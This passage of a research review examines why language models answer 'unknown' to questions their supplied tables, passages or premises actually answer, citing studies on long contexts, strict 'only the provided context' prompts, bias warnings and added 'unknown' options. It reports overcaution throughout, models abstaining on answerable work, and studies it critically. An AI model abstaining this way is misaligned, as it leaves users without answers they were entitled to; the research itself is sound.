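A correct quotation in the third check is good evidence that the model can find the figures, but not that it will use them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was told that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46, and was asked for x3. With a short prompt, it answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it said that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

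The same study measured reading and problem-solving separately. After the researchers added about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 out of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. GPT-4o's performance declined much less, by at most 8.5 percentage points on any of four tasks with up to 30,000 blank tokens. These are old models, and current ones may handle far longer inputs, but this result is the reason to repeat the growth question with the table alone after the model has quoted successfully.

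Zhang and Lu (2026) provide the best support for the supplied-values rerun. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, they showed models a picture of a scene and asked three separate questions about it. The first asked for a starting count, such as the number of chairs. The second described two changes to that count and asked for the final number. The third repeated the second but supplied the correct starting count. The table shows the results for 160 sequences of changes in 80 scenes.

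| Model | Starting count correct | Of those, final number wrong | Of those, fixed by supplying the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 104 | 64 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96 | 11 | 11 |

In 100 cases, the 9B model could report the starting count, but it still failed half of them when it had to carry the count forward itself. This gap was much smaller in the largest model. Both larger models solved every problem when the researchers gave the starting count and the changes as text, with no picture, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

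A second experiment tested whether the extra line helped only by repeating the right word. The questions asked how the position of one object relative to another, such as "behind", would change if a coordinate axis were reversed. One version of the prompt gave the correct relation as the starting point, and another included the same word but marked it as irrelevant. The 9B model answered 11 of 47 questions correctly with neither addition, 37 with the relation as a starting point, and 9 with the word marked as irrelevant. Neither addition improved the 4B model's results.

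Supplying a halfway result was less reliable than supplying the starting count. When the prompt gave the count after the first change but still described both changes, the 9B model got 65% right, compared with 100% when the prompt gave the starting count. Many of the 4B model's wrong answers matched the result of applying the first change again. With the sales table, the added line should therefore make clear that 200 and 240 already include both regions.

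Wording also matters when asking for an intermediate value. In text-only problems, the two larger models got 0 out of 96 right when the prompt identified the intermediate value only by its index, and 96 out of 96 when it described the value in words. Asking for "combined sales in the first year" is therefore safer than asking for "the first intermediate result".

Most of the failures in the picture study were wrong numbers. Only 18 of the 9B model's 104 errors on the full question were empty answers, and the other two models each gave three empty answers. The study shows that models can fail to use facts they can report, but it gives little idea of how often this leads to "unknown".

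### Excessive caution or a failure to read

Long legal judgments are a good test of whether a model answers "unknown" because it is too cautious or because it has not understood the text. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of United States Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, so courts should no longer follow it. The later decisions had a median length of 17,607 words. The models received the full text and one of two questions. The open question was which case or cases the decision had overruled. The direct question was whether it had overruled a particular case, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the choices. The right answer was always "true".

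| Model | Open question correct | Direct question correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 173 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 168 | 178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2 | 28 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" to 131 of the direct questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the models have too high a threshold for certainty, so they abstain even when the evidence is strong.

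Gemini 2.5 Pro's results support at least part of this explanation. The model named the overruled case in 173 pairs but confirmed only 100, so in at least 73 pairs it gave the right name when asked an open question but didn't confirm it when asked directly. It answered "false" only five times, so at least 68 of those answers were "unknown". Failure to find the relationship in the text can't easily explain them. Gemini may have remembered some famous cases from training, but it still had the answer. Possible causes include a high threshold and the presence of "unknown" among the choices.

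The explanation fits Qwen3 and Flash-Lite poorly. They could almost never name the overruled case, so a lower threshold would probably have given them more guesses. Their results look more like a failure to read the document.

A model that seldom answers "unknown" can give wrong answers instead. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied the relationship 55 times. It named the overruled case in 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards but only 35% of pairs from before 1882, which suggests that archaic language contributed to its errors.

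The study cannot show whether a lower threshold would help overall, because it had no pairs in which a later decision discussed an earlier one without overruling it. A program that always answered "true" would have scored 100% on the direct question. The researchers also asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but a model can reject that by comparing the dates. Asking Gemini to quote the sentence that overrules the earlier case would have better separated the two explanations, since a correct quotation followed by "unknown" would show that reading was not the problem.

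### Signals inside the model

The checks so far use only a model's written output. Researchers with access to the model's internal activations can also look there for signs that it detected that a question was answerable, even if it replied "unknown".

Early work used model activations to study the opposite error, answering a question when the evidence doesn't contain the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three open models passages with answerable and unanswerable questions. They trained a linear classifier to detect the unanswerable ones, using activations from 800 examples, taken as the model produced the first token of its reply. On questions that need facts from several passages, the replies of one model, Flan-UL2, scored an F1 of 6.8 out of 100 for detecting unanswerable questions, because it nearly always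 answered. The classifier scored 78.3 on the same model's activations, which shows that they contained information about answerability that the replies did not reflect.

This signal also affects behaviour, since erasing it from Flan-UL2's activations lowered the model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 31.2. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) uses the same subtraction of averages as Itai and colleagues to find a direction for unanswerability, this time using questions about passages. It scores a new question by the length of its activation along this direction, and a high score suggests that the model represents the question as unanswerable. Adding enough of the direction to the activations made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage was insufficient.

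In principle, this score could split unjustified "unknown" answers into two groups. If the growth question scores high, the model has mistaken it for a question like the profit one. If it scores low and the model still abstains, the error occurs later. However, most of the questions used to build these directions have answers that appear as phrases in a passage, so the resulting direction might give the growth question a high score simply because "20%" is not in the table. It would be better to build a direction from matched pairs that require calculation.

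It is tempting to use a model's confidence in its answer instead, since that is much easier to obtain. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows why this can mislead. He compared two scores on questions from the SelfAware collection, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One was the probability the model gave to its own answer. The other came from a classifier trained on its activations to recognise answerable questions. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, on scales where 0 is roughly the middle:

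| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The answerability score separates answerable questions that the model gets wrong from questions that have no answer. Confidence barely separates them because it is low in both cases. On a standard measure of separation, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all five models, activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, while confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67.

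For the growth question, low confidence could reflect uncertainty about the arithmetic or a judgment that the table lacks the necessary figures. A separate answerability score would let a tester distinguish the two. High answerability with low confidence would suggest a problem with the calculation, and a calculator might help. Low answerability would suggest a problem with how the model interprets the evidence or its scope.

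The near-perfect figures exaggerate how well this would work. SelfAware's unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from its answerable ones, and Wagner found that a classifier that saw only the words of each question reached 0.87. On questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption, words alone scored only 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for activations and 0.49 to 0.58 for confidence. Activations still did better, but by a moderate margin. None of these questions came with a table or passage, and only the developer can read the activations of a closed model.

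### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The quickest check would be to ask the model why it abstained. It will usually give a plausible reason, and Ling and colleagues found that this reason is nearly always a supposed fault in the question.

When a model is asked why it answered "unknown", it writes the explanation with that answer already in the conversation. The explanation may therefore describe what would justify the answer instead of what caused it. If a rule replaced the model's original answer with "unknown", the model has no record of the rule and can only explain a reply it did not give.

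Reasoning written before the answer is somewhat better evidence, but it too can fail to match the answer. The fact-checking judge concluded that claims were false and then marked them as supported, and the model with the padded algebra problem gave a missing value as its reason, although it had just stated that value.

Asking models to assess a question directly does not work well either. Wagner asked the five models whether each Reddit question rested on a false assumption. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four of them scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The fifth scored 0.43, slightly below chance, because it said nearly every question was free of false assumptions.

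An explanation can still suggest where to look. If the explanation is that South's second-year sales are missing, anyone can check the table. If the 90 is there, the next step is to ask the model to quote it.

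## Instructions that make models read the evidence too narrowly

### Two readings of "only the provided context"

Sometimes a model can derive the answer but abstains because of how it interprets its instructions. Many developers tell the model to use only the provided context so that it doesn't invent facts, but this instruction has two possible meanings.

The sentence can mean that the model must not add outside facts. The model then can't use what it learned about the company in training, but it can still calculate from the figures in the table, so it answers the growth question with 20%. The sentence can also mean that the model may state only what is written in the text. No cell contains 20%, so under this reading the model has to reply "unknown".

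A model that consistently followed the second reading could only quote the table. Besides percentages, it could not give the combined second-year sales of 240 or the difference of 60 between North and South, or even say that North sold more than South, because the table contains none of these.

Developers can easily miss the ambiguity, because an accountant told to use only this table would still add up its columns. Words such as "explicitly" and "infer" make the narrow reading more likely. "Infer" covers both guessing the regions' costs and adding 150 to 90, so a model told not to infer has to work out which of these the developer meant.

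Some developers really do want quotations only, and a model that abstains on calculations may just be following their instructions.

### Strict rules in published prompts

Three groups published detailed prompts in 2026 for questions about financial filings or long documents. Jiang and colleagues printed the prompts they used to write and check the questions in Fin-RATE. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which specialised prompts draft parts of an answer about a company's filings. *DocPilot* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches long documents page by page and writes code for calculations.

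| Prompt | Restriction | Rule about calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-RATE, checking answers about several years | An answer is incorrect if it contains a number without a clear source | Calculations may use only data in the context, and the checker verifies the steps |
| Fin-RATE, summarising one company's filing | Do not "fabricate, assume, or infer data not explicitly stated" | None |
| FINSKILLOPS, drafting an answer | If a requested fact is absent, state this instead of inferring it | Show the formula and steps for any derived figure |
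| DocPilot, answering | Reconstruct a quantity only if the document does not report it and "explicitly defines the derivation" | Compute the value when all the inputs are available, "rather than abstaining" |

Three of the four prompts allow calculation, so their writers had evidently thought about it. But the restriction and the permission are in separate rules, which can conflict. In the DocPilot prompt, one rule seems to forbid answering the growth question because the sales table does not define growth, while another requires an answer because the table has all four inputs. A model that gives more weight to the first rule will abstain.

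The DocPilot restriction is sensible for a figure that the report states, such as a profit margin, because the user probably wants that figure and not one that the model has recalculated with a different definition. But the same rule causes problems when the report never states the figure.

The FINSKILLOPS prompt has a similar weakness, since the requested growth rate is not in the table. Another rule reduces the risk by telling the model to list missing data only if the gap prevents an answer. The model can answer the growth question without a printed rate, but it cannot answer the profit question without costs.

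The Fin-RATE summary prompt has no such safeguard. The omission does little harm there because a summary of one filing needs few calculations, but a developer who copied the prompt's wording into a question-answering prompt would forbid the answer of 20%.

Jiang and colleagues used their strict rules to build the test, not to question the models. The prompt they print for company comparisons asks for an answer based on the provided context, so the strict rules cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 had so many "failure" replies on those comparisons. The prompt also tells the model to output only the final answer, so readers cannot check how the model reached it.

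### Measured effects of stricter wording

These prompts don't show how often strict wording causes an unjustified "unknown". Measuring that would require asking a model the same questions with and without permission to calculate, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from studies that changed other instructions.

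Ma and colleagues report a related case from testing new instructions for their system. The system proposes short instructions to prevent errors it has made before, and adopts one only if it doesn't make any correct answer wrong on a protected set of 120 questions. Over twelve rounds, the system proposed 33 instructions and adopted six. It rejected one called "Table Row Lock" because two correct answers became wrong. The instruction prevented the system from combining figures from several rows, which some questions required.

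The system also rejected a rule that required quoted evidence for numbers, after the rule made answers less clear and made a correct one incorrect. These counts are very small, and the paper does not report whether the answers that stopped being correct became "unknown" or wrong figures. The procedure is still worth copying. Before adding a restriction to a prompt, a developer can test the restriction on a fixed set of calculation questions that the system already answers correctly.

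*MisleadQA* (2026) made a larger comparison, testing models with a default prompt and a stricter "context-faithful" prompt. The stricter prompt required models to answer only from applicable context, not to correct that context with outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or contradictory.

| Context supplied | Result | Default prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
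| A passage with the correct answer | Chose the correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| The same, plus a passage that does not apply | Chose the correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Only a passage that does not apply | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Only a passage that does not apply | Chose the tempting wrong answer | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | Abstained | 1.7% | 44.5% |

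The stricter prompt worked as intended in the last three rows, but it also led to about seven fewer correct answers per hundred when the right passage was there. According to the study, the prompt changed several requirements at once, so the results do not show which clause caused the loss. None of the clauses mentions calculation, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much a ban on derived figures would reduce correct answers.

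*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports false-unknown rates for models that answer from supplied documents. Averaged over Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, and Llama 3.1 8B on 21.3%. The study concludes that prompt design is important, which may well be true, but these rates compare models and can't be used to estimate how much a better prompt would help.

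Researchers disagree about what a model should do with the context it receives. In one condition of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a plausible false answer replaces the correct one in a passage, and the model is supposed to abstain. Under MisleadQA's stricter prompt, a model given only a false passage is supposed to give the false answer, because the applicable context supports it. A model cannot satisfy both answer keys unless its instructions specify whether to trust the passage.

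### The BBQ bias test

The best measurements of how a cautionary instruction affects models' answers to answerable questions come from research on social bias. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes of gender, race, religion and other characteristics. Each question has three options, including a version of "unknown", and comes with one of two kinds of context.

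For example, in an *ambiguous* context, the reader learns only that a woman and a man had both missed a lot of work lately. The question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. The context doesn't include the answer, so "can't be determined" is correct, and a model that picks the woman is probably relying on a stereotype.

The *disambiguated* context adds that the woman has been working on her own projects, while the man's child has been having problems and needed extra care. The answer is now the man. No sentence mentions family obligations, so the model has to recognise that caring for one's child counts as one. "Can't be determined" is still an option, but choosing it is now an unjustified "unknown".

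Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, gave BBQ to three models, first with no warning about bias and then with three kinds of warning:

- After the model had answered, a second message told it to remove bias from its answer and choose again.
- The prompt ended with "The answer that does not contain bias about" the characteristic in question "is", and the model completed the sentence.
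- The prompt asked for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, and the model reasoned about how to avoid them before choosing.

The table shows how often the models chose "unknown". Higher is better in the "justified" columns, and lower is better in the "unjustified" columns.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: justified | Llama 2 7B: unjustified | Mistral 7B: justified | Mistral 7B: unjustified | GPT-3.5: justified | GPT-3.5: unjustified |
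|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 44.9% | 31.2% | 35.9% | 13.4% | 78.6% | 7.1% |
| Choose again | 34.5% | 16.8% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 87.4% | 30.9% |
| Complete the sentence | 57.7% | 42.4% | 90.0% | 77.1% | 93.2% | 44.5% |
| Reason about bias | 62.0% | 43.3% | 85.3% | 54.3% | 98.0% | 26.8% |

The warnings raised the rate of unjustified "unknown" answers in eight of the nine comparisons. The effect was largest for Mistral. When it had to complete the sentence, it recognised 90% of the ambiguous contexts but also chose "unknown" for 77% of the questions that the text answered. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 77.3% to 17.1%.

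When GPT-3.5 reasoned about bias, it answered "unknown" more often whether or not the context contained the answer. Its justified "unknown" answers rose by 19 percentage points and its unjustified ones by 20, so the warning about bias did not make it better at telling the two kinds of context apart.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests a reason. They showed the models a context with an answer and asked whether the two together contained bias. On questions about physical appearance, Llama 2 replied yes for 99% of the biased answers to ambiguous contexts, but also for 97% of the correct answers to disambiguated ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 89% and 79%. If a model classifies the correct answer as biased, a request for an unbiased answer will make it more likely to answer "unknown".

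This resembles the misreading of "use only the provided context". An instruction not to rely on stereotypes forbids one kind of outside belief and still lets the model use what the text establishes, yet these models also stopped drawing conclusions that the text supported. The comparison is limited because BBQ requires no arithmetic and, unlike a sales table, covers sensitive subjects, on which developers may have trained the models to avoid committing themselves.

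In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on the BBQ questions about gender, nationality and religion. One prompt told the model in advance not to rely on certain characteristics ("prefix prompting"), and another had it examine its first answer for bias and then answer again ("self-debiasing"). They also tried holding the activations of bias-related neurons at a fixed value, without changing the prompt.

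| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: ambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B: disambiguated | Llama 3.2 3B: ambiguous | Llama 3.2 3B: disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 91.2% | 59.0% | 84.6% |
| Prefix prompting | 75.1% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| Self-debiasing | 87.7% | 73.0% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| Fixed activations | 74.5% | 89.0% | 68.1% | 80.0% |

These figures are accuracies, and the paper does not report how many of the correct answers lost in disambiguated contexts became "unknown" and how many became the wrong person. But the pattern matches Yang and colleagues' results, and Lin and colleagues also suspect that such prompts push models towards "unknown" even when the context is clear.

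The size of the trade-off also depends on the method. Llama 3.1 reached almost the same accuracy on ambiguous contexts with prefix prompting as with fixed activations, but its accuracy on disambiguated contexts fell by five percentage points with prefix prompting and only two with fixed activations.

The five models in these two tables date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest whose size is public has 8 billion parameters. Stronger models may follow a warning about bias and still accept what the text establishes, but these results don't show whether they do.

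### How the usual bias score hides the cost

Many studies of BBQ report a *bias score* that leaves out "unknown" answers. For disambiguated contexts, it is

s = 2 × (B ÷ N) − 1,

where N is the number of definite answers and B is the number of those that match the stereotype. The score is 0 if half the definite answers match it and 1 if all of them do.

Suppose a model gives definite answers to 90 of 100 answerable questions, and 54 of those answers match the stereotype. Its bias score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. After a warning about bias, it gives only 20 definite answers, of which 11 match the stereotype. The score halves to 0.1, but the model now abstains on 80 questions whose answers are in the text.

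Similarly, Mistral got its best bias score in both kinds of context from the one of four prompts that made it complete the sentence. In disambiguated contexts, the score improved from 4.7% to 3.1%, but the model lost more than three-quarters of its correct answers. A developer who chose a prompt by its bias score would have picked the worst of the four for answerable questions.

The score does not always improve when a model abstains more. GPT-3.5's score in disambiguated contexts got worse with two of the three warnings. The formula contains no term for abstentions, so the score does not show whether a model has become fairer or has stopped answering.

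Averaging accuracy on ambiguous and disambiguated contexts is only partly better. With self-debiasing, Llama 3.1's average rose from 72.8% to 80.4% because its 33-point gain on ambiguous contexts outweighed its 18-point loss on disambiguated ones. In ordinary use, where most questions may have an answer, the same change could easily make the model worse. Reporting the false-unknown rate on disambiguated contexts beside the bias score would prevent both mistakes.

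### When strict wording is worth its cost

In medicine, law and auditing, readers often have to trace every statement to a source, and a false statement can do serious harm. A medical record may list metformin without giving a diagnosis. Most people who take it have type 2 diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome, so a summary that added "diabetic" could mislead the next doctor. A witness who reports hearing a shot and then seeing a man running has not said that the man fired it. Auditors have to match figures to invoices or ledger entries, which they can't do directly for a figure that a model calculated.

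Models do sometimes answer questions that the evidence leaves open. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked 1,500 questions about facts that patients' records did not state. Given the full record, four models gave a definite answer to 9% to 30% of them. Given only the most recent visit, they did so for 1% to 12%, so a longer record made them more likely to answer without support. These results show why a hospital might want a strict prompt, but they can't be used to estimate how many useful answers the prompt would prevent, because every question in this part of the test calls for an abstention.

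Most of the danger comes from assumptions rather than derivations. If a record prescribes 500 mg of a drug twice a day, anyone can check that the daily dose is 1,000 mg, even though the record may not state that total. Similarly, a lawyer can check the length of a lease against its start and end dates, and an auditor can check a sum if the reply lists the invoices. These readers need to see where each figure came from, and a derivation can show them.

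One practical advantage of quotation is that a simple program can check whether every number in a reply appears in the source. Checking a calculated figure means checking the inputs and redoing the arithmetic. Models make mistakes in these calculations even under careful instructions. Ma and colleagues describe a comparison of product categories in which their system gave the 2023 shares as 60.7%, 36.8% and 2.5%, although the amounts in the table it cited gave 64.3%, 30.8% and 4.9%. The prompt had asked for explicit denominators and formulas. If nobody will check the calculations, there is a reasonable case for allowing only quoted figures.

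The value of a strict prompt also depends on how often the evidence is sufficient. In MisleadQA, the stricter one lost 7.4 correct answers per 100 questions when the right passage was present, and avoided 14.2 wrong answers per 100 when only an inapplicable passage was. Suppose a search step finds the right passage for 90 of every 100 questions and an inapplicable one for the other 10:

- correct answers lost: 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.7
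- wrong answers avoided: 0.1 × 14.2 = 1.4

The stricter prompt is then worth using only if a wrong answer does nearly five times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If the search finds the right passage only half the time, a wrong answer needs to do about half as much harm as a correct one does good. This calculation assumes that the lost answers became abstentions, and it doesn't count correct answers from memory as a benefit. A hospital may well decide that its errors are harmful enough at either rate, while a sales manager probably would not.

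### Wording that permits derivation

A prompt can forbid outside facts without forbidding arithmetic if it treats them separately. For the sales table, it might read:

> Answer from the table below. Do not use facts about the company from anywhere else. If the table states the figure asked for, give it as stated. Otherwise, you may calculate it from the table, using arithmetic, the ordinary meaning of words and standard formulas. Show each step, and name the row and column of every figure you use. Do not guess a missing figure. If the answer depends on a figure that you can neither find nor calculate, reply "unknown" and name that figure.

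The third sentence keeps the useful part of DocPilot's rule about reported quantities. The fourth explains that a document can contain the needed information without stating the answer. It also replaces "infer" with a list of permitted steps. For documents other than tables, this list should match the testers' standard for permitted inference. The last two sentences keep the model from taking permission to calculate as permission to make assumptions.

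A model that follows this prompt should reply along these lines:

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| By what percentage did combined sales grow? | 20%. North and South together sold 120 + 80 = 200 in the first year and 150 + 90 = 240 in the second. The rise is 40, and 40 ÷ 200 = 20%. |
| How much profit did the regions make in the second year? | Unknown. Profit is sales minus costs, and the table does not give the costs. |

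The steps make the calculated reply easy to check, because a reader can find the four inputs in the table and redo the sums. In a system that handles thousands of documents, a program can do this instead if the model puts the inputs, the formula and the result in separate fields. An instruction to "output only the final answer" would remove the steps, so a developer who needs a bare number should ask for the steps in one field and the number in another.

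A developer who wants only quoted figures should write that instead, and should also change the word for a missing one:

> Report only figures printed in the table. If the requested figure is not printed there, reply "not stated". Do not calculate it.

"Not stated" is a true reply to the growth question, and it implies that a calculation may still be possible. "Unknown" or "cannot be determined" would wrongly suggest that the table does not contain enough information to answer the question.

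No published results exist for either prompt, so anyone who adopts one should test it. The permission to calculate can be tested by running the same prompt with and without that sentence on matched pairs, such as the growth question with the full sales table and with South's second-year figure deleted. If the permission works, the model will answer more questions about the complete tables and still reply "unknown" for the incomplete ones. If it also starts inventing South's missing sales, it is treating guessing as calculation, and the sentence about missing figures needs to be more explicit.

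## What happens when "unknown" is offered as an option

Many tests and forms give a model a fixed list of answers that includes "unknown". The option lets the model report a real gap in the evidence, but it may also lead the model to abstain when the evidence contains the answer. To measure this, Ling and colleagues gave models the same problems with and without the option. The first version of their study, from 2025, was called *WakenLLM* and used older models. The revised version tests three commercial models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

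### The effect of a third option

The main experiment uses 500 problems from each of two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives a statement and premises that prove it either true or false, so "unknown" is never correct under the three-way rule.

A program generates the FLD problems, using nonsense so that general knowledge is no help. One asks whether Kendra is presidential. The derivation has four steps:

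1. The eccentric waxes animalism and does not still Manzoni, so the eccentric is an adventure.
2. Anyone who is an adventure entrenches meningoencephalitis, so the eccentric does.
3. If the eccentric does that, the greenbottle is a thirstiness.
4. If the greenbottle is a thirstiness, Kendra is presidential.

When GPT-5.4-nano had to choose between "true" and "false", it wrote out this chain and answered "true". When "Unknown" was also available, it wrote that no fact states that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, and answered "Unknown". This is correct but irrelevant, because it can be derived, like the growth rate in the sales table.

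Across FLD and FOLIO, the three models abstained on 34.5% of the problems when they had the option, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than the abstention rate because the models would have got some of those problems wrong anyway. Abstention ranged from 38.6% to 69.4% on FLD and from 15.4% to 22.2% on FOLIO, whose problems use ordinary English and need shorter derivations.

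Ling and colleagues warn that the models, which ran on a partner company's servers, performed very differently from the public versions. The comparisons between prompts are still useful, but the percentages may not apply to the public models.

### Changes that made little difference

Several follow-up experiments changed one detail of the prompt or settings at a time.

| Change | Effect on the abstention rate |
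|---|---|
| Label the three answers A, B and C | At most 6.3 points |
| Replace "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" | No significant change |
| Replace "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" | At most 6.2 points |
| Put "Unknown" first or second instead of last | At most 4.1 points |
| Raise the temperature (randomness) from 0 to 2 | At most 7.4 points, upwards |

Models offered "True", "False" and a random word, "Triangular", chose "Triangular" about as often as they had chosen "Unknown". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. But their prompt still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", so the models may have treated "Triangular", the only remaining label, as meaning "undetermined". Removing "undetermined" from the prompt as well would test the claim properly.

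Abstention was also fairly consistent. Given three more attempts at each problem it had abstained on, the model abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. If every problem had been equally likely to draw an abstention, the figure would have been 8.2%. This rules out random variation as the main cause, but a model that can't find a proof would also fail repeatedly on the same problems.

### Longer proofs and stronger models

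Abstention on FLD rose with the number of steps in the proof (correlation 0.32), and the correlation was similar for all three models. But the rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps, so proof length can't fully explain the abstentions.

The researchers also tested four sizes of Gemma, a family of open models, before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. In the two smallest sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest sizes, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy but hardly affected abstention, partly because the larger untuned models already abstained more. Other evidence on how training affects abstention is also mixed.

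A second logic test suggests that stronger models make this error less often. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated arguments from random real-world sentences and asked models to label each conclusion true, false or uncertain. "Uncertain" was correct for 34.9% of the items, but GPT-4o-mini chose it for 67.7%, GPT-4o for 55.3% and GPT-5.5 for 43.0%. Even if GPT-5.5 labelled every uncertain item correctly, it also chose "uncertain" for at least 12% of the items whose premises gave an answer. The equivalent minimum is 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4o-mini. The models always had the "uncertain" option, so the test does not show how much of the error the option caused.

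### Four-option questions

Adding "Unknown" as a fifth choice to ordinary four-option exam questions had little effect in Ling and colleagues' study. Models abstained on at most 7.4% of the questions in any dataset, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. Most of these questions were easy for the models, which only partly explains the low abstention. Models also rarely abstained on LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams, where their accuracy without the extra option was only 51% to 73%.

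One possible reason is that the instructions differed. The logic prompt said that a statement could be "undetermined", while the exam prompt added the fifth choice without mentioning that possibility. Another possible reason is that exam questions let a model compare four candidates and pick the best, even if it can't prove that answer is right.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found something similar when they asked models to pick a valid solution to an allocation problem from a short list. No model chose "none of the above" when the list contained a valid solution, and the models chose it too rarely when every listed solution was invalid.

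Four candidate answers do not always prevent abstention, though. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 questions about findings from Arctic research, each with four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". Each question had one version with the correct answer among the four and one without it. When the correct answer was included, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the three Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The models had no source text and may not have known the findings, so these were not unjustified "unknown" answers, but they show that some models readily use such an option when a question is obscure. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that, in medicine, offering an abstention option increased abstention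 far more than altering the questions did.

### How many answers did the models know?

Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation" and argue that models often choose "Unknown" even when they have the answer. Their main evidence is that when they reran the problems without "Unknown", the models correctly answered about 66% of those they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

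Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

0.66 = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so k = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

The researchers also estimate that the models could have correctly answered about a third of the questions they answered "unknown". Across combinations of model and dataset, the share ranged from about 5% (GPT-5.4-nano on FLD) to 67%.

The researchers call 32% a strict lower bound, but the true share could be lower. A model may guess right two times out of three without being able to prove any of the answers. It may also default to "false" when it finds no proof, which would raise its score if the correct answer to most of the problems it had abstained on was "false".

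The rerun also gave the models more help than the original prompt did. Their first attempt was still in the conversation, and a follow-up message told them to pay more attention and said the problem "can be reasoned out". Removing "Unknown" was itself a clue that a proof or disproof existed.

The original runs without the option provide a rough check on the rerun's estimate of k. When "Unknown" was added, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. If the option did not change accuracy on the problems the models still answered, they had originally been right on 19.8 ÷ 34.5 = 57% of the problems on which they later abstained. The same correction for guessing then gives k = 0.15, about half the rerun's estimate.

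The correction also changes how to interpret what the researchers consider their clearest case. On FLD, GPT-5.4-nano answered 61.9% of the problems correctly without the "unknown" option and abstained on 69.4% with it. They argue that uncertainty can't explain why it abstained on more problems than it had answered correctly. But a model that knows only 24% of the answers and guesses the rest will also score 62%.

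| Model on FLD | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Estimated share it did not know | Abstained when offered "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% |

Both models abstained about as often as they would have if they had chosen "Unknown" whenever they couldn't find a proof. These totals don't show whether they abstained on those problems in particular, but GPT-5.4-nano's rerun score of 52.5%, close to chance, suggests that it mostly did.

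### Failed searches for a proof

Failed searches would therefore explain much of the effect. The model looks for a proof, stops without finding one and reports that the statement is undetermined. The "unknown" is still unjustified, because the premises determine the answer, but the model isn't withholding an answer it has found. Removing the "unknown" option may make the model search longer, as GPT-5.4-nano did in the Kendra problem, or just guess.

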